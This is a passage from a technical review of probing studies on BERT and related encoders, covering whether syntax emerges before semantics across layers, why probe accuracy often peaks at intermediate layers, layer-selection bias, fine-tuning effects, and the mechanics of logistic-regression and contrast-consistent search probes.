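| Semantic roles | The part that a phrase plays in an event, such as the one who acts |
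| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | Properties of a participant, such as whether it acts deliberately |
| Relation classification | How two things are connected, such as an object and its destination |

Tenney and colleagues ran the tasks on BERT-base and on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. They report that the information needed for the tasks emerges in a consistent order: part of speech in the lower layers, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.

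They also warn that the order describes averages and that single decisions can depart from it. In one example, from a sports report, a player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe had settled on "toronto" as the thing acted upon. The entity probe first labelled it as a place and only changed to an organisation, the team, between layers 3 and 7, so the supposedly higher-level decision came first. The order was closer to the pipeline in a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is the name of an organisation. The part-of-speech probe changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity probe from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and the semantic-role probe began to label the name as the one who acts in layers 6 to 9.

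### Early gains in every task

Niu and colleagues correlated each of Tenney and colleagues' two measures with the positions of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005) and weak for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), so the evidence for the pipeline comes almost entirely from the expected layer.

A high expected layer can mean that a property becomes readable late or that it becomes readable gradually. In BERT-base, the expected layer would be 6.5 if all the gain came in equal parts at layers 6 and 7, but also if each of the twelve layers added the same amount. In BERT-large, equal gains across all layers give 12.5, well above the value for a task whose gains come mostly in the first few layers.

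The second explanation fits Tenney and colleagues' data better. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came at layer 1. Coreference and the other tasks at the end of the pipeline differ mainly in that their gains continue into later layers. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread across layers, and this measure correlated with pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). They conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information more evenly distributed.

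They also object to averaging layer numbers at all. Layers have an order, but the step from layer 1 to layer 2 isn't necessarily as big as the step from layer 11 to layer 12. Instead, they ranked the 24 gains of BERT-large by size and compared the ranking with depth. The resulting rank correlation is 1 if the gains shrink at every layer and −1 if they grow at every layer, so tasks that BERT solves in late layers should have low values.

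| Task, in pipeline order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relation classification | 0.261 |

All eight values are positive, so the gains tend to shrink with depth even for the most semantic tasks. The values still fall along the pipeline (r = −0.793), but much of this correlation comes from the tasks at the two ends, part of speech and relation classification. Without them, the correlation for the remaining six tasks is only about −0.44. Coreference has the third-highest value of the eight, ahead of constituents and semantic roles, which shows how much of the published order depends on multiplying each gain by its layer number. This doesn't prove that coreference is early, because Niu and colleagues had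 to read the ranks off unlabelled bar charts, and a ranking gives a negligible gain as much influence as a large one.

### Data that change the order

Even when the expected layer is the measure, the order of two tasks can depend on which examples the dataset contains. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) looked at context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that a prediction involves. This is the length of the name for a named entity, and the distance between the two words for a grammatical relation. They repeated seven of the eight tasks on BERT-base, leaving out part of speech, and confirmed Tenney and colleagues' measurements. They then recalculated the expected layer for examples of similar context length. For several tasks, including coreference and dependencies, the expected layer rose as they included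 examples with longer contexts.

A difference in example length between datasets can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while named entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the dependency dataset consists mostly of long examples and the entity dataset mostly of short ones, the averages are close to 6 and 4, and dependencies appear to come second. Slobodkin and colleagues found that in BERT, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of context lengths, but the order reversed when they compared long-context dependencies with short-context entities.

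Allowing every possible mixture of lengths for each task can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so about 96% of them are still ruled out. The gap between semantic roles and coreference could shrink to almost nothing but didn't reverse, while proto-roles and relation classification could come in either order. Some of the mixtures were extreme, so a fairer comparison gives both tasks the same distribution of lengths. Even then, one gap changed by 1.24 layers and another shrank by 86%.

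Probing results depend on the labels as well as the examples. Linguists have several competing systems for describing semantic roles. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared three of them on the same sentences with a multilingual BERT. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as agent and instrument. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, such as buyer and seller for a purchase. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that the choice of system affected which layers the probe used, in ways that made linguistic sense, and also found differences between the English and German versions of the same system.

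Tenney and colleagues used PropBank, so their finding that semantic roles follow syntax concerns the most syntactic of the three role systems. Kuznetsov and Gurevych point out that proto-roles and relations didn't fit the same pattern. Part of the difference between systems could be statistical. The English data have about 23,900 role examples, which the probe must sort into 5 PropBank roles or 189 FrameNet roles. That averages almost 4,800 examples per PropBank role and 126 per FrameNet role, and a probe may favour different layers just because it has fewer examples of each label.

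### Other languages and other encoders

De Vries and colleagues tested the pipeline on BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and on multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages. They probed both models on Dutch text for part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference, using six datasets. Both models showed roughly the same order as the English BERT. The mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, always earlier in the multilingual model than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a model with many languages and a large vocabulary has to start converting its states back into specific word pieces sooner.

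Comparing mixing weights alone can mislead, because a layer's contribution depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. If the vectors at one layer are a tenth as long as those at another, that layer needs ten times the weight to have the same influence. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured these lengths in BERT and in XLNet, an encoder trained to predict the tokens of a text in shuffled order. The lengths were similar across BERT's layers, but XLNet's embeddings were far shorter than its later states. A probe on XLNet can therefore give the embeddings a large weight only because they are short.

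Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and measured description length with Voita and Titov's online code. They divided the length of the uncompressed labels by the description length to get a compression ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the states didn't help, and higher is better. They compared BERT and XLNet with ELECTRA, which was trained to detect tokens that a second network had replaced. The three models' best layers gave similar compression for dependencies (BERT 15.3, XLNet 14.1, ELECTRA 16.2), but the information was easiest to read at different depths. The centre of gravity, which is the average layer weighted by compression, was lower in XLNet than in BERT and higher in ELECTRA.

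Their explanation is that BERT and XLNet must recover exact tokens at the top, while ELECTRA must judge whether a token fits its context, which may keep linguistic information useful until later layers. The three models also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, but it does show that a peak found in BERT doesn't carry over to another encoder with the same number of layers. Their centre of gravity also differs from the expected layer because it weights each layer by its score instead of by its gain over the previous layer. A property that is equally readable at every layer gets a value of 6 in a twelve-layer model, even though nothing improved after the embeddings.

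### Variation within a task

Average accuracy on a task can also hide large differences between examples, so the same accuracy at two layers can come from different words. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 part-of-speech probes, one for each of the thirteen levels of each model. All 26 gave the correct tag for 85% of the test words, so the shape of the curves comes only from the remaining 1,720. Among these, accuracy on function words such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Nouns became readable early, verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers. Probes on later layers also confused nouns with adjectives more often than probes on early layers did, but made fewer errors of other kinds.

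Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that allows for this variation. It learns to choose mixing weights for each sentence separately, first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers, instead of using one set for all sentences. They applied it to BERT-base on ten tasks. Two concern the surface of a sentence (its length and which words it contains), three its syntax (such as whether two neighbouring words have changed places), and five its meaning (such as tense). They trained each probe with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights over 30 rounds of training.

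The layer with the highest weight varied across sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer for six of the ten tasks and 2.4 layers for tense. On the swapped-words task, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. Token positions were much more stable. For nearly every sentence, GridLoc chose the same token at every layer, and the choice made sense: the verb for tense, the subject noun for whether the subject is singular or plural, and the conjunction for whether two joined clauses were in the wrong order.

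The exception was the task of predicting the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, where GridLoc on average gave prepositions the most weight around layer 3, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. Parts of speech should sit together at the first stage of a pipeline, so Niu and colleagues take this spread as evidence that BERT's layers have a structure the pipeline doesn't capture. They also infer that BERT represents parts of speech, since the probe never received such labels. The second conclusion is less secure, because English has few prepositions and a probe could recognise them as individual words. GridLoc's weights also show only what helped the probe.

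In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) divided syntax itself into smaller parts and found a clearer order. They used a structural probe, which learns a linear map under which the distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the syntax tree. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of its links that are correct. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link from "major" to "stir" is inside a phrase, while the link from "concert" to "caused" attaches a whole phrase to the main verb. Someya and colleagues calculated a separate expected layer for each type of link, using 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

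In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links to the main verb had the highest expected layer for all four sentence patterns tested. In BERT, the structure inside a phrase therefore seems to become readable before the structure of the clause. This comparison avoids some of the earlier problems because it uses the same sentences and the same probe for both types of link. But links to the main verb often span more words than links inside a phrase, so context length could explain part of the result.

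Someya and colleagues also linked this order to BERT's behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. They found that the clause structure formed at different layers when BERT preferred the correct verb than when it didn't, and they suggest that there is an optimal time to build this structure. However, BERT-base was right on 984 of 1,000 examples and BERT-large on 983, which leaves only 16 and 17 failures, too few to support a general claim about timing.

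### Which orderings survive

The best-supported ordering places surface information before everything else. Besides running GridLoc, Niu and colleagues re-analysed a published set of single-layer scores for the same ten tasks. In those scores, sentence length and word content peaked at layers 3 and 4, and no other task peaked before layer 6. The rank correlation between a task's peak layer and its type (surface, syntactic or semantic) was 0.596. GridLoc, which uses a different kind of probe, gave a similar correlation of 0.503. This is unsurprising, since word content in particular is a property of the input.

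The claim that syntax emerges before semantics is more interesting, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Without the two surface tasks, the correlations fall to 0.269 for the peak layers and 0.134 for GridLoc. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9. It is also debatable whether tense or noun number counts as semantics, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out. The expected layer separates syntax from semantics much more clearly, but partly because it counts slow improvement as late improvement.

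Some narrower statements are safer. Probing accuracy for part of speech improves mostly in the first layers, according to both the expected layer and the ranking of gains, and short-range links become readable before long-range ones in several tasks. The order of semantic roles and coreference is less certain, because it holds when context length changes but reverses when we rank the gains. Exact layer numbers generalize least, because they change with the model, the measure and sometimes the random seed.

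It is unclear how far even the safer statements apply beyond BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, found that this research concentrates too heavily on English, on BERT and on phenomena that are easy to test, such as part of speech. Models did well on these phenomena, but their results were weaker and more variable on those that involve both syntax and meaning, such as what a pronoun can refer to. These cases would most directly test a pipeline from syntax to semantics.

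The measure also determines whether scores fall at the last layers. Single-layer probes often score lower there, but Someya and colleagues saw no such drop, which they attribute to using cumulative mixtures. If a probe still has access to layer 8, its score doesn't drop much when the information becomes harder to read at layer 12.

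## Why readability often peaks before the last layer

When each probe reads only one layer, the best score often comes from a layer below the last. If $S(\ell)$ is the held-out score at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, then for many tasks

$$\max_{\ell<L}S(\ell)>S(L).$$

The inequality doesn't specify which earlier layer scores highest or by how much it beats the last one. Readability can rise until just before the last layer and then dip, or peak at mid-depth and decline from there. It can also stay almost flat, so that a tiny difference determines which layer scores highest. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "intermediate-layer advantage" for a stronger claim, that layers around mid-depth often encode richer features that generalise better.

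### Three shapes in one encoder

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes for seventeen tasks on every layer of six language models, including both sizes of BERT. The table gives the probes' scores for six tasks. Chunks are short phrases, and conjuncts are the expressions that a word like "and" joins.

| Task | BERT-base: best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 | BERT-large: best layer | Score there | Score at layer 24 |
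|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 7 | 92.6 | 89.4 | 14 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 8 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 16 | 96.2 | 91.1 |
| Named entities | 9 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 17 | 84.4 | 74.8 |
| Conjuncts | 9 | 43.9 | 39.3 | 17 | 47.8 | 34.4 |
| Grammatical errors | 11 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 19 | 46.5 | 41.3 |
| Coreference | 11 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 21 | 81.1 | 79.4 |

All three shapes occur in BERT-base. The score for chunks peaks at layer 7 and falls at every layer after that. The score for grammatical errors peaks at layer 11 and loses 3.4 points in the final layer. The score for coreference forms a plateau between 74.9 and 76.9 across all thirteen levels, so the embeddings alone do almost as well as the best layer.

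The drops are usually much larger in BERT-large than in BERT-base. Its named-entity score falls 9.6 points between the peak and the last layer, compared with 2.1 in BERT-base.

Liu and colleagues concluded that no single transformer layer is best for every task, but that the best layer for a given task is usually near the middle. In BERT-large, performance on every task peaked between layers 13 and 21 of 24, so "near the middle" is only loosely accurate there. In the recurrent versions of ELMo, by contrast, the first layer above the word vectors was consistently the best.

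### How general the pattern is

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked for the same pattern in newer models and on other tasks. They tested BERT, the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, LLM2Vec (which converts a decoder to use attention in both directions), and Mamba (which uses recurrence instead of attention). They used each layer's output as a text embedding for 32 English tasks, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around mid-depth.

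Only ten of the 32 tasks involve training a classifier to sort texts into categories. The other 22, such as clustering and judging sentence similarity, compare the vectors directly, as Reimers and Gurevych's similarity rankings did, so a 16% gain on such tasks doesn't imply a similar gain for a trained probe.

In a talk about the work, Skean and colleagues recommend testing layers between 20% and 70% of the way through a model. In BERT, the best layer for named entities lies above this range, narrowly in BERT-large (layer 17 of 24, or 71%) and more clearly in BERT-base (layer 9 of 12, or 75%).

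By contrast, when Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers for the content of photographs, accuracy in four of them rose all the way to the last layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, as a decoder predicts text, and its accuracy peaked in the middle. But in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran nearly 90,000 probes on vision models and found that intermediate layers could beat the last one in other types of model too, particularly on rough drawings. Choosing a better place to probe helped more on datasets that were harder for the models.

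### Predicting the masked word

One explanation is that BERT's last layers specialise in predicting masked words. The output head has to recover each masked word from the final hidden state, so the last layers should make that word's identity easy to read, perhaps making grammar and meaning harder to read.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested how the training task shapes the layers. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on three tasks: predicting masked tokens, predicting the next token, and translating. They then estimated how much information a token's hidden state held about the input token at each layer. They took five million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted their hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and measured how much the cluster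 revealed about the input token.

Information about the input token fell from layer to layer in the model that predicted the next token, and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The recovery is consistent with the data processing inequality because a token's state can gain information from other positions.

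Some tokens in the masked-word model's input were random replacements, and the model had to predict the original words. At those positions, information about the replacement fell with depth while information about the original word rose. Voita and colleagues therefore describe two stages, in which the lower layers collect context and lose some information about the input token, and the upper layers use the context to predict the original word.

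To see what happened to grammar, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether the occurrences with the closest hidden states had the same CCG supertag, a detailed label for a word's grammatical role in its sentence. In the masked-word model, the supertag mattered less in the higher layers. The identity of neighbouring words mattered most at layer 2. Both results fit the explanation, since the final state has to distinguish "film" from "movie" but doesn't have to make the word's grammatical role equally prominent.

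Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar trade-off between general features and features specific to the training task, since a vector of fixed size has limited room. They tested it on ELMo by training a new classifier on each layer to predict the next and previous words. In the version of ELMo built from six transformer layers, the top layer was best at this. But probes on that layer scored 88.0 for chunks, compared with 92.2 at layer 2, and 66.4 for coreference, compared with 72.5 for the embeddings. Fayyaz and colleagues' results for ELECTRA, which doesn't have to recover exact words, also fit the explanation.

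Specialisation explains some of BERT's curves better than others. In BERT-large, the named-entity score stays between 84.0 and 84.4 from layer 14 to layer 20, then drops to 74.8 over the last four layers, as we would expect if those layers were converting states back into words. The chunk score, however, has already fallen almost three points by layer 20. If specialisation also causes that decline, it must begin well before the output layer.

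Limited space in the vector doesn't fully explain the decline either. A linear probe can give zero weight to irrelevant directions, so adding word identity to a state of 768 numbers needn't harm a probe for grammar. The last layers must also weaken the older features or mix them with others. Two of the vision models whose accuracy rose through the last layer, BEiT and MAE, are trained to reconstruct masked patches of an image, so masked prediction doesn't always produce a late decline, at least when the probed property is the content of a photograph.

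### Discarding noise before content

Skean and colleagues offer another explanation. Early layers still carry a lot of detail that is irrelevant to most tasks, and late layers may have compressed the text too much, so the middle layers have the best balance between removing noise and keeping content.

They measure compression with prompt entropy. Put the hidden states of one text's tokens into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, which show how the states are spread over perpendicular directions. Then

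$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

Low entropy means that the token states lie mostly along a few directions. If all eight token states of "The film was not bad." lay on one line through the origin, a single $p_i$ would be 1 and the entropy would be 0. If they were equally long and perpendicular to each other, every $p_i$ would be 1/8 and the entropy would be $\ln 8$, or about 2.1.

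In Pythia, a decoder, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with repeats of other tokens in the text, entropy in the middle layers fell further, which suggests that these layers compress redundant input. In their talk, they report that choosing the layer with the lowest entropy, which needs no labels, improved performance by 5–10%.

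BERT-base's prompt entropy stays high from layer to layer, and its other measures of representation quality also change less than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT needs less compression because every token can attend to the whole text. These measures describe the geometry of the states on Wikipedia text, and BERT's task scores still change a lot between layers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the chunk score in BERT-base was 69.9 at layer 0 and 92.6 at layer 7.

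BERT's curves therefore peak before the last layer without the compression that is supposed to explain the peak. The correlation between these measures and task performance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be correlated across the layers of a single model, whether or not one affects the other.

The explanation also depends on what counts as noise. Word order is noise for a probe that detects a review's topic, but essential for one that has to tell "not good but bad" from "not bad but good". And if BERT's mapping from sentences to states is reversible, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, later layers can make information harder to read but don't discard it.

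### Reading the wrong vector

A falling curve could also mean that the information is easy to read from a vector the probe doesn't receive, perhaps another token's state. In Voita and colleagues' masked-word model, a token's state became less related to its neighbours after layer 2, but the neighbours still had their own states. A probe that reads only one token would miss any information held in the others.

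Readability may also peak at a point within a layer rather than at its end. Odonnat and colleagues tested this on nine decoders from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. As in GPT-2, the running vector in these models, called the residual stream, is a true sum. A layer's hidden state is the value of the residual stream at the end of that layer.

Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points in every layer, including the outputs of attention and of both normalisation steps. They averaged the vectors over tokens and trained more than 54,000 logistic regression probes on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages.

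Moving the probe from the last hidden state to the hidden state at 60% of the model's depth helped little, and the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.3, with a mean of about half a point. Probing the second normalisation step at the same depth raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the last hidden state, with a mean of 2.4. Odonnat and colleagues propose probing there as a fixed rule for language models. This gave higher accuracy than the last hidden state in about 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

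The second normalisation step rescales the residual stream between attention and the feed-forward network. The stream is its only input, so by the data processing inequality its output cannot contain more information than the stream does. The gain must come from making that information easier to read. One plausible reason is that a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the average of the raw stream, whereas normalisation brings all the vectors to a similar length before they are averaged. A low score on the residual stream can therefore reflect how the researcher read it more than the information it contains.

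Probing a better point within each layer makes information easier to read, but readability still peaks before the last layer. In all nine models, the second normalisation step was easier to read at some intermediate layer than at the last one. The best layer was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and about halfway through the others. Averaging over tokens didn't remove the peak either, so neither the choice of token nor the choice of module can fully explain it.

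The 60% rule probably does not carry over to BERT, whose hidden states are already normalised. In BERT-base, 60% depth is layer 7. In Liu and colleagues' data, the hidden state at layer 7 scores higher than the last one on four of the six tasks in the table above, by 3.3 points on chunks and less than a point on each of the other three. It scores 3.5 points lower on conjuncts and 1.4 lower on coreference. The average gain across the six tasks is less than 0.1 points.

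### The best of twelve noisy scores

Part of the best layer's advantage can also come from chance, because researchers choose that layer after seeing the scores. Suppose a property is equally readable at every layer of a twelve-layer encoder, with a true probe accuracy of 85%. A test set of about 1,275 examples gives each measured accuracy a standard error of one percentage point. Some layers will score above 85% by chance and others below, and the researcher will pick the one with the highest score.

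If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$, the best of $n$ equally good layers has an expected score of

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\ell}\hat S(\ell)\Big]=S+c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $S$ is the true score, $\hat S(\ell)$ the measured score at layer $\ell$, and $c_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For twelve layers $c_n$ is about 1.63, so the best layer will appear to have an accuracy of 86.6% on average. The last layer's score has no such bias, since its position was fixed in advance. The researcher will therefore see an average advantage of 1.6 points for the best layer where none exists. Some earlier layer will beat the last one in eleven experiments out of twelve. With 24 layers, the expected error rises to about 1.9 points.

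Real errors are correlated, because the probes usually share a test set and neighbouring layers have similar states. A test item that is hard at layer 8 is probably hard at layer 9 too. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the bias shrinks to $c_n\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because errors that all layers share don't change their ranking. With $\rho = 0.75$, the bias in the example is 0.8 points instead of 1.6. The bias is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, since chance then has less effect on which layer scores highest.

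Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias. The researcher trains the probes on one set of examples, picks the layer that scores highest on a second set, and reports that layer's score on a third. In the example, the winner's score will still be about 1.6 points too high on the second set. On the third set it will average 85%, because luck on one set of examples doesn't carry over to another. The researcher may still pick a layer that isn't the best, but the reported score will be an unbiased estimate for the layer she picked. To compare it with the last layer, she should score both on the third set and estimate the uncertainty of the difference, which is often smaller than that of either score.

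Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this problem by calling the gain from the best combination of layer and module an "oracle" gain, because finding that combination requires the test scores. A 32-layer model with eight modules per layer has 256 combinations to choose from, though averaging over 24 tasks reduces the noise. Their fixed rule is less affected, but they derived the 60% figure from the best depths of the same nine models on the same tasks, so its measured gain may also be slightly too high.

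Choosing the best-scoring layer after the fact cannot explain the large drops. Named entity scores in BERT-large fall by almost ten points, mostly over four consecutive layers, each worse than the one before. For coreference in BERT-base, layer 11 beats layer 12 by 0.1 points, which is too small a difference to be good evidence that the last layer is worse.

### Fine-tuning moves the peak

If the last layers specialise in the training task, training on a new task should change what information is easy to read from them. Fine-tuning can test this because it continues BERT's training on a labelled task, adding a new output layer and allowing the encoder's weights to change.

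Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers and doesn't make the model forget linguistic information. Fine-tuning for parsing changed most of the model, while fine-tuning to answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another made much shallower changes. Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on sentences unlike the fine-tuning data, so a layer curve may move less when the probe's texts come from a different source.

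*A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found a similar division between layers. Fine-tuning on reading comprehension made BERT's states better for recognising coreference, question types and answer boundaries, but only above layer 5. Tests on synonyms and abbreviations showed almost no difference.

A change in the top layers can move information to new directions without destroying it. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) trained probes on the original BERT to recognise the semantic class of a word in context, then fine-tuned BERT on other tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and read its states with both the old probes and newly trained ones. At layer 11 of the BERT fine-tuned on parts of speech, new probes scored 0.735, down 0.100 from before fine-tuning, so much of the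 information was still readable. The top layers changed most, particularly when read with the old probes. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) likewise concludes that the higher layers change only slightly and not arbitrarily. Even a slight change may move a peak, because a linear probe depends on a single direction and the best layers' scores often differ by a fraction of a point.

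In an informal 2026 experiment with one random seed, the named-entity score in BERT-base peaked at layer 5 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on named entities moved this peak to the last layers and left the results of the part-of-speech and chunk probes largely unchanged. The peak moved in the expected direction, but the size of the shift is uncertain because Liu and colleagues found the peak before fine-tuning at layer 9, using the same collection of news texts.

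Odonnat and colleagues saw a similar change in a vision model. When the new images differed greatly from the original training data, probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it rose steadily towards the last layers, much like Alain and Bengio's curve for a network trained on the probed classes from the start.

These shifts support the specialisation account because they show that the position of a peak depends on what the output has to predict. They don't prove that masked-word prediction caused the original decline. Fine-tuning also supplies labels for the probed property, and training on those labels might make the property easier to read in the last layers, regardless of what those layers did before.

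## How logistic regression and contrast-consistent search read the same layer

A logistic-regression probe uses labels to choose a direction in an encoder's hidden states, without changing the encoder as fine-tuning does. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) chooses a direction in the same states without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's hidden states. They tested it on six models, including the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and compared it with logistic regression.

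### Fitting a direction to labels

Logistic regression gives each hidden state $h_i$ a probability $p(h_i)=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$ and compares it with the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{LR}}(w,b)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p(h_i))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss. If a review is favourable, a predicted probability of 0.9 that it is favourable gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

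The second part is a penalty on large weights. The researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$, ideally on separate data. The penalty matters because hidden states have so many dimensions. An online code tutorial, *Discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, fits a logistic-regression probe with 1,536 weights to 75 reviews. With more weights than examples, some direction will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence about the hidden states, and only accuracy on held-out examples is informative. Once the training examples are separated, doubling $w$ and $b$ raises the probability the probe assigns to every correct label and lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. With a penalty, the probe favours directions along which the two classes lie far apart,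 because those need smaller weights.

### One question, two answers

CCS starts with two copies of each question, each followed by a different answer. Suppose the question is whether the review "The film was not bad." is positive or negative. One text, $x^+$, contains the review, the question and the answer "positive". The other, $x^-$, is identical except that the answer is "negative". The two texts form a contrast pair, in which exactly one answer is right. The model processes them separately, and the researcher stores one hidden state from each, $h^+$ and $h^-$. Burns and colleagues used the last token's state.

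CCS can work even when the answer isn't at the end of the text. It still worked on product reviews when Burns and colleagues put the answer in the middle of DeBERTa's input.

Some of their datasets have more than two possible answers. For news articles, they paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and put the two in random order. Building such a pair requires knowing the correct topic, so the data preparation sometimes uses labels even though the CCS loss does not.

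### What mean subtraction removes

The two halves of a pair differ in their answer word as well as in whether the answer is right. A probe could satisfy CCS by using the answer word alone, giving every text ending in "positive" a probability of 1 and every text ending in "negative" a probability of 0. Its outputs would be confident and consistent, but it would classify every review as favourable.

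To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of each group:

$$\tilde h_i^+=h_i^+-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde h_i^-=h_i^--\mu^- .$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average state of all the texts with the answer "positive", and $\mu^-$ is the average for "negative". Each average contains what its group has in common, mainly the effect of the answer word. Subtracting each average from its own group gives both groups a mean of zero along every direction. Information about whether the answer is right can remain, because it depends on the review as well as on the answer word.

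Subtracting each group's mean fully preserves the difference between right and wrong answers only if the two answers are correct equally often, as Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. If half the reviews are favourable, the coordinate averages zero in both groups, so the subtraction doesn't change it. If 90% are favourable, its mean is 0.8 in the "positive" group and −0.8 in the "negative" group. For a favourable review, the subtraction then shrinks the gap between the two answers from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise can reverse it. If every review is favourable, the gap disappears.

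In Angsten and Hays's tests on film reviews, CCS became less accurate as the imbalance grew, but it was surprisingly robust on some other datasets. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which again requires labels.

Most versions of CCS also rescale the states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes dividing by the standard deviation of each group, while Burns and colleagues describe dividing by a value based on the average length of the group's vectors. Without a penalty on its weights, the probe could compensate for the scale by making them larger or smaller. But AdamW, the usual optimiser for CCS, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which makes small-scale features harder to use. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned set of notes on the original code, says that scaling matters a lot with even slight regularisation.

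### The loss, worked by hand

CCS applies one weight vector $\theta$ and one bias $b$ to each half of the pair:

$$p^+=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde h^++b),\qquad p^-=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde h^-+b).$$

These are meant to be the probabilities that "positive" and "negative" are the right answers. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CCS}}=\underbrace{\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}} .$$

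The consistency term is zero if the two probabilities sum to one. The confidence term is zero if at least one of them is zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
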